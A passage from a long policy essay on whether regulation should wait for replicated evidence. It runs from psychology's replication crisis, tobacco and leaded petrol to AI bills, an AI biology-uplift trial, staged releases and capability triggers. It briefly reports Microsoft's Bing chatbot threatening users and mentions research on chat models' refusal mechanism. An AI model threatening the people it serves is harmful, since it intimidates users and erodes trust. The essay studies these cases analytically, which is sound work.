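2. Scientists can establish this only by repeating controlled studies.
3. For some technologies, nobody can carry out such studies before deployment.

Governments should therefore not regulate those technologies before deployment. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Few people openly defend all three premises, and most of those who ask for more evidence about AI would not accept the conclusion. But the first two are common in arguments about regulation, and there are good reasons to take the second seriously.

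The third premise is true only of some questions, since another laboratory could repeat the rat studies before the sweetener went on sale.

### Why people ask for replication

A finding from a single study often does not reappear when someone repeats the study. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published its repetitions of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 percent of the repetitions found one, and the effects in the repetitions were on average half as large. Some psychologists replied that several repetitions differed too much from the originals to be fair tests.

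Laboratory biology, which is closer to the sweetener's rat studies, has similar problems. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. When it ended in 2021, after eight years, its researchers had repeated only 50, partly because the papers left out details they needed. The typical effect in the repeated experiments was 85 percent smaller than in the originals.

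Chance explains some of these failures. Suppose scientists investigate 1,000 suspected hazards, of which 100 are real. A good study detects a real hazard 80 percent of the time and reports a hazard where none exists 5 percent of the time. The first round of studies produces 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms (5 percent of 900), so more than a third of the positive findings are wrong. If regulators wait for a second positive study, about 2 false alarms remain (5 percent of 45).

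| Chance that a study detects a real hazard | Regulators act after | Real hazards caught | Real hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | One positive study | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| 80 percent | Two positive studies | 64 | 36 | 2 |
| 36 percent | One positive study | 36 | 64 | 45 |
| 36 percent | Two positive studies | 13 | 87 | 2 |

Waiting for the second study removes nearly all the false alarms. If the studies are good, regulators miss 16 more of the 100 real hazards than they would by acting after the first. If the studies are weak, as is common for diffuse threats, they miss 87 of the 100 in total.

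The demand for replication has prevented at least one serious mistake. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children and suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). If governments had withdrawn the vaccine because of 12 cases, many more children would have caught measles.

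Needless precautions can also kill people. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself had caused. The estimate does not show whether the shutdown prevented a second accident, but the death toll was high enough that a government should want good evidence before ordering another shutdown.

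### Causes that scientists established without experiments

Scientists have often established a cause without a controlled experiment. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, discussed how in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). He listed nine things to consider, including how strong the association is, whether different people have observed it in different places, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether an experiment supports it. He thought all nine were useful but none was indispensable.

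One of Hill's examples was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, when less than one death was expected. All the extra deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, animal experiments had until recently given no support, and Hill knew of no similar study. He still saw no difficulty in concluding that the work was dangerous.

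Replication mainly protects against chance results, and chance was not a plausible explanation for the deaths at the refinery. If the expected number of deaths is one, the probability of 16 or more occurring by chance is less than one in a trillion.

Researchers also had to study smoking without a controlled experiment, since they could not make thousands of people smoke for thirty years. By 1964 they had completed 29 studies that looked back at patients' smoking and 7 that followed smokers and non-smokers forward in time. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, and it was hard to think of anything else about smokers that could explain so large a difference. Hill gave more weight to agreement between different methods than to exact repetition of a single method.

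Repeating a study exactly cannot correct an error in its method. In an example that Hill borrowed, researchers ask hospital patients about recent troubles at home and compare those having ulcer operations with those having hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may postpone a hernia repair. The ulcer patients will therefore report more troubles even if troubles do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way will reproduce this bias.

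Several studies found that the sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 Congress required a warning on American products that contained it. Most scientists now think the tumours came from a mechanism that does not operate in people. Another rat study would probably have made the warning look more justified, because the mistake was to assume that people would react as rats do.

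### Slight evidence and strong evidence

Hill also thought that how much evidence people need before acting depends on the action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because he expected little harm if he was wrong. He would need fair evidence to make a factory replace an oil that probably caused cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel in their homes that they disliked, or give up cigarettes or sugar. Hill was applying the reasoning behind the threshold formula without putting numbers on it.

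Withdrawing a drug for morning sickness, his first example, proved more harmful than he expected. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, one such drug, stopped selling it because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although studies had found no good evidence that it did. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy then rose in the United States and Canada. American regulators did not approve the same combination of ingredients again until 2013.

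A measure can seem less burdensome than it is because the people it burdens are easy to overlook. This is a reason to estimate the burden more carefully, but it doesn't justify demanding the same proof for every measure. The first premise is reasonable if "regulate" means banning a product that many people depend on, but much less so if it means asking a company to print a warning.

### The same demand applied to safety

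A company that calls its product safe is also making a causal claim, that the product will not cause serious harm. We can therefore rewrite the first premise to say that a company should deploy a technology only if scientists have established that it is safe. If the other two premises stay almost unchanged, the conclusion is that nobody may deploy the technology.

The two arguments use the same scientific standard and reach opposite conclusions only because they place the burden of proof on different sides.

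People who want the government to bear the burden can answer that the state uses force and companies do not, so the state should have to justify itself first. This political argument is strongest when a product endangers only the people who choose to buy it, and weaker when it endangers others, as an AI model would if it helped someone attack a hospital.

They can also say, correctly, that safety is harder to prove than harm, since one clear case may show that a product is dangerous but no number of clean cases shows that it is safe. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, but even a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each flight would have had a 5 percent chance of nine successful flights in a row. The difficulty of proving safety is a reason not to ask companies for certainty, but it doesn't justify asking them for no evidence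 at all.

Medicine already requires the seller to provide controlled replication. Since 1962 American law has required drug makers to show through controlled studies that a drug works, and for decades regulators normally asked for at least two. This requirement delays some good drugs, and rare side effects still appear only after the drug goes on sale. But it would be odd to say that scientific standards require the opposite for other technologies.

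### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

If precaution often produced needless rules, that would be a strong reason to ask for more proof. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. They compared 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms with the best scientific reviews they could find. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk was not real.

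| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| It was a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

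The most harmful of the four false alarms was the American government's response to swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey had fallen ill, and one died. The new strain resembled the flu that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme. By then, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Six of the patients had died, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

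Hansen and Tickner say that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists believed at the time. Waiting for a controlled replication would have meant waiting for a second outbreak. The government could have made and stored the vaccine, but officials feared they could not distribute it quickly enough once people fell ill.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Their figures support the more modest claim that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor. They called an alarm false only if there was good evidence of safety, so every unsettled case counted against the critics. If all 32 unsettled cases prove harmless and governments acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

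The critics also chose the cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how often precautionary rules in general are mistaken. Some false alarms may never be discovered, because people have little reason to study a banned product. And the definition leaves out Bendectin. Hansen and Tickner list it among the alarms that led to no regulation, but the drug still left the market because people feared it was harmful.

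They suggest that governments can correct needless rules quickly. That was true of the vaccination programme, but their own account of food irradiation is evidence against the claim. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983.

### Leaded petrol and tobacco

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run better. The following year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. At a government conference in 1925, Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the manufacturers, said they would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed it was an actual danger to the public. But he argued that they should not give up such a useful product because of mere opinions. The manufacturers, who had suspended sales, resumed them in 1926.

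Kehoe later led much of the American research on lead for about forty years, with industry money. He found lead in the bodies of people in a remote Mexican village and took this as evidence that some lead in the body was natural, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. As leaded petrol spread around the world, it became steadily harder to find the unexposed people needed for a controlled comparison.

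In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Manufacturers of lead additives sued, arguing in part that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol was harming anyone. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled against them, five to four. The majority wrote that, for a law meant to prevent harm, they would "not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters.

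Tobacco companies also asked for more research, and they paid for some of it. In a statement published in hundreds of newspapers in 1954, American cigarette makers disputed the evidence about lung cancer and promised to support further studies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped with the company's campaign to delay action and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

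The vaccine case shows that Green's "always" is too strong. Asking for more evidence is reasonable when there are 12 cases but unreasonable when 36 studies agree. Because the request sounds the same either way, a regulator has to look at the existing evidence and ask whether the new study could be done in time and would change anyone's mind.

### Two American rules about scientific evidence

In January 2021, near the end of President Trump's first term, the EPA adopted a rule that would have changed how it weighed the studies behind its regulations. It would have given less weight to important research on how harm varies with dose if outsiders could not obtain the data and check the results.

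Checking someone's data can reveal mistakes and fraud, but it is not replication, because nobody makes new observations. It is also hard to reconcile with medical privacy. The Six Cities study of 1993, one of the main reasons for American limits on fine soot, followed more than 8,000 people for over 14 years. The researchers had promised to keep the participants' health records confidential. An independent team later made the same promise, analysed the records without publishing them, and reached broadly the same results.

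The rule lasted less than four weeks. A federal judge in Montana ruled that the EPA had wrongly treated it as a procedural rule and brought it into force at once. The Biden administration then asked him to cancel it, and he did on 1 February. He did not rule on whether a regulator should set aside evidence that outsiders cannot check.

Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which covers all federal agencies and cites the failure of many findings to replicate. The order calls for federal science to be reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, among other things. It also discourages agencies from relying on "overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are relevant to the decision. Agencies published their plans for carrying out the order that August, and no court had struck it down by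 the end of the year.

Good scientists already follow most of the order's principles. Its effect depends on what officials do when a study falls short of them. Officials will probably make better decisions if they treat a lack of replication as one weakness among others, but they will miss many real hazards if they ignore every study that nobody has repeated, as in the last row of the table above.

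### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

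In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof that a model had already hurt people. He objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

The investor Martin Casado argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers proposed a narrower condition, that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

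Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can fairly easily stop a model from making openly prejudiced statements, but several studies have found subtler prejudice in models trained to avoid such statements.

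Casper and colleagues therefore propose 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. Such rules could require developers to register their most capable models, let outsiders assess them, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025, and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

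Reporting rules avoid the replication argument almost entirely. A ban on models that can attack power grids limits what companies may build or release, so its supporters need evidence that such models are dangerous. To justify a rule that makes companies report break-ins by their models, officials only have to show that they don't know enough about break-ins and that the reports would help. The argument's first premise is about harm, and it gives no reason to postpone a rule meant to find out whether there is any harm.

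Opponents can answer that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden, especially for small companies, and that disclosure rules may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports do lead to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. The second reply is partly right, but officials can also misread a report, and a company that expects this may avoid tests that could embarrass it. Casper and colleagues also worry about secrecy, and they quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a design's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer may find it.

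Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had business connections they did not list, including an executive position at Meta. Readers should know this, but it does not make the argument wrong. The same is true of the similarity Casper and colleagues find between recent statements about AI and old ones about tobacco. In 1965 cigarette makers were denying evidence that already existed. For the worst dangers of AI, much of the evidence does not exist yet, so a person who asks for it may be sincere.

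By 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Newsom, accepted predictions as evidence, noting that we do not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. In *Science* that July, Bommasani and a larger group also called for policies that would generate evidence, such as more testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues had allowed that limits on what companies may do can sometimes wait. The two sides still have no agreed standard of proof for such limits.

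### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes test Casado's question about marginal risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

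For eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that laboratories work with routinely. The main question was how many of them would complete the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
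| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the results | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped in smaller ways, because the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The last row gives the researchers' best overall estimate, though they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that the models raise a beginner's chance of success by about 40 percent, but the true chance with AI could be anywhere from a quarter lower to more than two and a half times as high as without it.

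These results would not satisfy a government that wanted proof of harm or one that wanted proof of safety. They do not rule out that the models could more than double the number of people able to make a virus, which would be a serious danger. The trial does make a fivefold increase unlikely for those models and users, and it shows how poorly tests of knowledge can predict practical help. One of the models was OpenAI's o3, which according to Bommasani and colleagues had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

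The range is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the same chance shown for weak studies in the table near the start of this discussion. A rough calculation suggests that a new trial would need about 700 participants for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

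Models also changed faster than the trial could measure them. The participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August, about six weeks after they started, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before they finished. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. If another team had started a replication that day and taken as long, it would have published in mid-October, when even the newest models in the first trial would have been more than a year old.

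If the second team had tested the 2025 models again, it would have learned more about models that most people had stopped using. If it had tested newer ones, a different result might have meant that the first trial was wrong or that the models had improved, and it would have been hard to tell which. A rule that requires two matching trials before anyone acts would therefore always apply to old models, unless the effect of AI changed very little between models.

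By Hill's reasoning, the government can adopt some measures without waiting for a second trial. Filters that block a narrow set of dangerous biology questions impose a fairly small burden, although they sometimes hinder honest researchers, so the slight evidence we have may be enough to justify them. Keeping AI out of biology altogether would slow medical research, and this trial is much too weak to support it.

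### Which AI findings can be repeated

Laboratory findings about a model's behaviour are among the easiest in science to repeat. A second team can give the same model the same questions thousands of times in an afternoon, without recruiting participants. It can also examine the model's internal workings. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in 13 chat models a single pattern of internal activity largely determined whether the model refused harmful requests. The models' weights are public, so anyone with suitable computers could check the result.

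It is reasonable to demand replication for findings of this kind, and replication often takes only a few days. The main obstacle is access, because outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on a hosted model once its developer withdraws or quietly changes it. A government that wants replicated evidence could require developers to keep old versions available to researchers. Even a replicated finding would apply only to the tested model under test conditions, so the evaluation gap would remain.

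Trials with people, like the one in biology, are harder to repeat because they take months, and a second team may not be able to use the same models or find participants with as little experience of AI. Researchers can still compare several such trials to look for a trend, which may be more useful than repeating any one of them exactly.

The effects of wide use are the hardest to replicate. If AI models change how a generation learns to write, or how many people attempt fraud, this will happen once, while schools, laws and the models themselves are also changing. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users, but the two groups will differ in other ways. They could randomly assign some students to work without AI for a term, but that would not show what happens to a school where everyone has used it for ten years. As AI spreads, researchers may also have the problem Kehoe had in Mexico,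 because the students they choose for comparison will probably have used AI already.

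## Acting in reversible steps while evidence accumulates

Nobody can rerun the arrival of AI in schools and offices, but governments and companies can influence how fast it arrives. If it arrives in small steps, they may learn something from each one before the next.

Economists first worked out the value of this kind of patience for natural areas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, considered decisions like whether to build in a wild valley. A government that builds now can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build later and may learn how much people value the valley. A cost-benefit analysis that ignores this difference makes building look better than it is. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of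 the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a product would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 200. Once the company has released it to everyone, nobody can prevent the harm. Releasing it now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0

Never releasing it is also worth 0, so a regulator who considers only these two options has no reason to prefer either.

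She could also wait for one period. If research during that period shows for certain whether the product is harmful, she will refuse it if it is and allow it if it isn't. There is a 90 percent chance that the product is harmless, which would leave one period of benefit, worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. She gives up the first period's benefit but avoids an expected harm of 20.

Waiting is worth nothing if only use can reveal the harm. When the second period starts, the chance of harm is still 10 percent and a release would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so she would refuse again.

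In that case she could allow the product for a tenth of the customers first. They get a benefit of 1, and the expected harm to them is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the harm appears, she withdraws the product. If it doesn't, she allows the product for everyone, which gives the full benefit of 10 in the second period. The expected net benefit is 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
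| Release to everyone now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Wait, and research reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, but only use can reveal the truth | No release in either period | 0 |
| Release to a tenth, and the harm shows in proportion | 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |
| Release to a tenth and stay there, when the harm appears only at full scale | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Release to a tenth and then to everyone, when the harm appears only at full scale | 1 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −9 |

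The last row is the worst in the table. If the harm appears only at full scale, a small release will go well regardless, so its success is no evidence about whether a full release is safe. A regulator who treats it as evidence does worse than one who releases the product to everyone at the start.

The figure of 8 also assumes that a small release is sure to reveal the harm. If it has only a one in ten chance of doing so, a clean first period lowers the chance of harm from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent. Expanding would then add 9 of benefit and about 16 of expected harm, so she should not expand. If the chance of discovery is proportional to the share of customers, she would have to start with more than half of them for a clean first period to justify expanding.

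A "period" also has to be long enough for the harm to show. The sweetener's kidney damage takes about ten years to appear, so selling it to a tenth of the country for one year would reveal almost nothing.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds in the valley. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". The whole difference between the 9 and the 0 for waiting comes from this assumption.

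### When expected learning justifies caution

Many decisions are about how much to do, not whether to do it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied people who consume a good that may cause damage later, and who expect to learn more about the damage from future research. Expecting to learn more is not necessarily a reason to consume less in the meantime, because people can cut back later if the news is bad, which makes it less dangerous to consume a lot now.

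Gollier and his colleagues found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Both are properties of a utility function u, which gives the value a person places on each level of consumption c. Risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how strongly she dislikes a gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much more she saves when her future becomes riskier. For the function that economists use most,

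u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more, and in this model such people would have no reason to be more careful now merely because they expect to learn.

This result assumes that people can make up for consuming too much early on by consuming less later. If they can't, as in the wild valley, Arrow and Fisher's reason for waiting applies again. A government therefore needs to know whether a later cut would undo an earlier mistake, and it can't infer this from the expectation of better science.

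### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to technologies like generative AI. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them cannot switch back.

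Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. Let μ be the chance that the technology is disastrous and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is. By Bayes' theorem, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disastrous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

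A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. The expected loss is the yearly chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the damage it would then suffer. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

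| Extra growth from the new technology | Safest sector switches after | All sectors have switched after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points a year | About 18 years | About 40 years |
| 1.8 percentage points a year | About 9 years | Almost 60 years |

The middle column follows from their rule and figures. A faster-improving technology reaches the safest sectors sooner but the most dangerous ones later. It would do more damage in a disaster because it would be more capable, and its distant benefits are so large that a few years' delay matters relatively little.

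Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or creating a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They warn that nobody knows the true values of the numbers in their example, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrative.

Their model also assumes that learning does not depend on use. A disaster would occur at the same time, and everyone would learn from it, even if no sector used the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use might speed up learning.

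Joshua Gans changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), where the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. He finds that if adoption is also reversible, the need to learn is a reason to adopt faster.

The earlier example shows why. Let the harm of 200 fall evenly over the two periods, so that withdrawing the product after the first prevents half of it. Full release is then worth

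10 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

which beats waiting if waiting teaches nothing. Release remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 18 percent. Without the chance to learn and stop, the limit would be 10 percent.

If adoption is irreversible, Gans's answer depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. A regulator who would have adopted AI anyway should hold back somewhat, while one who was moderately pessimistic may have reason to adopt a little to learn more about it.

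Gans thinks laboratories can find a product's direct effects but not what happens when everyone adjusts to it. In a school, for example, AI may make students harder to assess and so discourage them, while over the years it also gives them new ways to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) he recommended small experiments instead of a pause. In his own model, however, a small experiment has only a small chance of finding the harm, which is a reason to be careful with that recommendation. Such experiments work best for harms that each user suffers separately, such as bad medical advice, and worst for harms that depend on everybody using AI at once.

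Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who can learn both by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and by doing, as in Gans's. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that depends on what she has learned so far. She sets the cap at the scale where she would stop if she ran the company herself with only her own information.

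The regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knows. If the company goes slower than the speed limit allows, it keeps the chance to stop when bad news arrives, and in the model this never leaves society worse off than going at the full permitted speed would. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to replace. But the model has one company and no foreign rivals, and the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, which she lacks under uncertainty.

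### Release as an experiment on the public

In these models a regulator may expose people to a harm partly in order to learn about it. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing a technology is an experiment on people if society can learn about it only by using it. He adapted the principles of medical research into sixteen conditions for such experiments.

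Some of the conditions limit the damage. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and somebody should monitor the results. The people in charge should contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop.

Other conditions protect the people involved, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Van de Poel asked for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than signed consent from each person, because a pedestrian, for example, can't opt out of meeting driverless cars.

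An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers can meet several of these conditions. The developer can start with a few customers, monitor them and withdraw the model, and a customer can stop using it. But a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help is also part of the experiment, and it cannot opt out.

The conditions can also conflict. Scaling up slowly protects most people, but it puts the early risk on a few, who may not be the ones who benefit. And if the harm appears only at full scale, the last step is still dangerous after a slow start. Van de Poel's framework can help identify what is wrong with a release, but it doesn't set a minimum score for one.

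### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once held off on an experiment of this kind. By 1974 they could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

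Scientists generally complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

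The moratorium gave scientists time to design precautions. Much of the evidence about the danger came later, while the NIH guidelines still restricted the riskier work. Volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1979 government scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and given the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from about that time. Human insulin from modified bacteria reached patients in 1982, so the moratorium had not delayed medicine for long.

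James Watson signed the letter but later regretted it and thought the fears had been exaggerated. The mouse experiment supports his view of the danger, but it had not been done in 1974.

Control was easier then than it is with AI. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants that an agency could withdraw. Nobody was selling a product yet. A reviewer could usually tell from a written plan whether an experiment was of the dangerous kind. Scientists could also test one of the main fears directly, using mice in a contained laboratory. Few companies can build a frontier model either, but they have investors, paying customers and rivals. Some of the dangers of AI also depend on what millions of users do.

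### Staged release and agreed triggers

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage but could not have taken back the weights it had already published. The small versions also wrote less convincingly than the full model, so forgers' lack of interest in them was weak evidence of what forgers would do with the full model.

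Developers now more often widen access to a finished model in stages. Anthropic, for example, first gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. But it chose them because it trusted them, so their use could not show how often criminals would misuse such a model.

With a capability trigger, a developer or a government decides in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has a certain ability. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic could act without waiting for someone to be harmed because the trigger depended on what the model might be able to do.

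Another advantage of agreeing in advance is that people can discuss what to do about a model that can attack power grids before anyone knows which company will build it first, and so before anyone has billions of dollars at stake in the answer. But if the test for that capability is weak, it may never trigger the agreed response.

The people who set a trigger can also change it. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

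There is a serious argument for both changes. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the danger may hardly fall, and the careful company loses its influence. But a promise that makes an exception for this case is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result about policies that nobody has reason to replace does not address this problem, because their model leaves out rivals.

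A government can write a trigger into law so that one company can't loosen it alone, but legislators may choose the wrong trigger. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, which is quicker than passing a new law, but the regulator could also loosen them.

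### Building the power to act first

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality", in which governments build up their ability to regulate AI before restricting it heavily. They argue that nobody can predict what advanced AI will be like and that rules are hard to change once adopted. They also argue that hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

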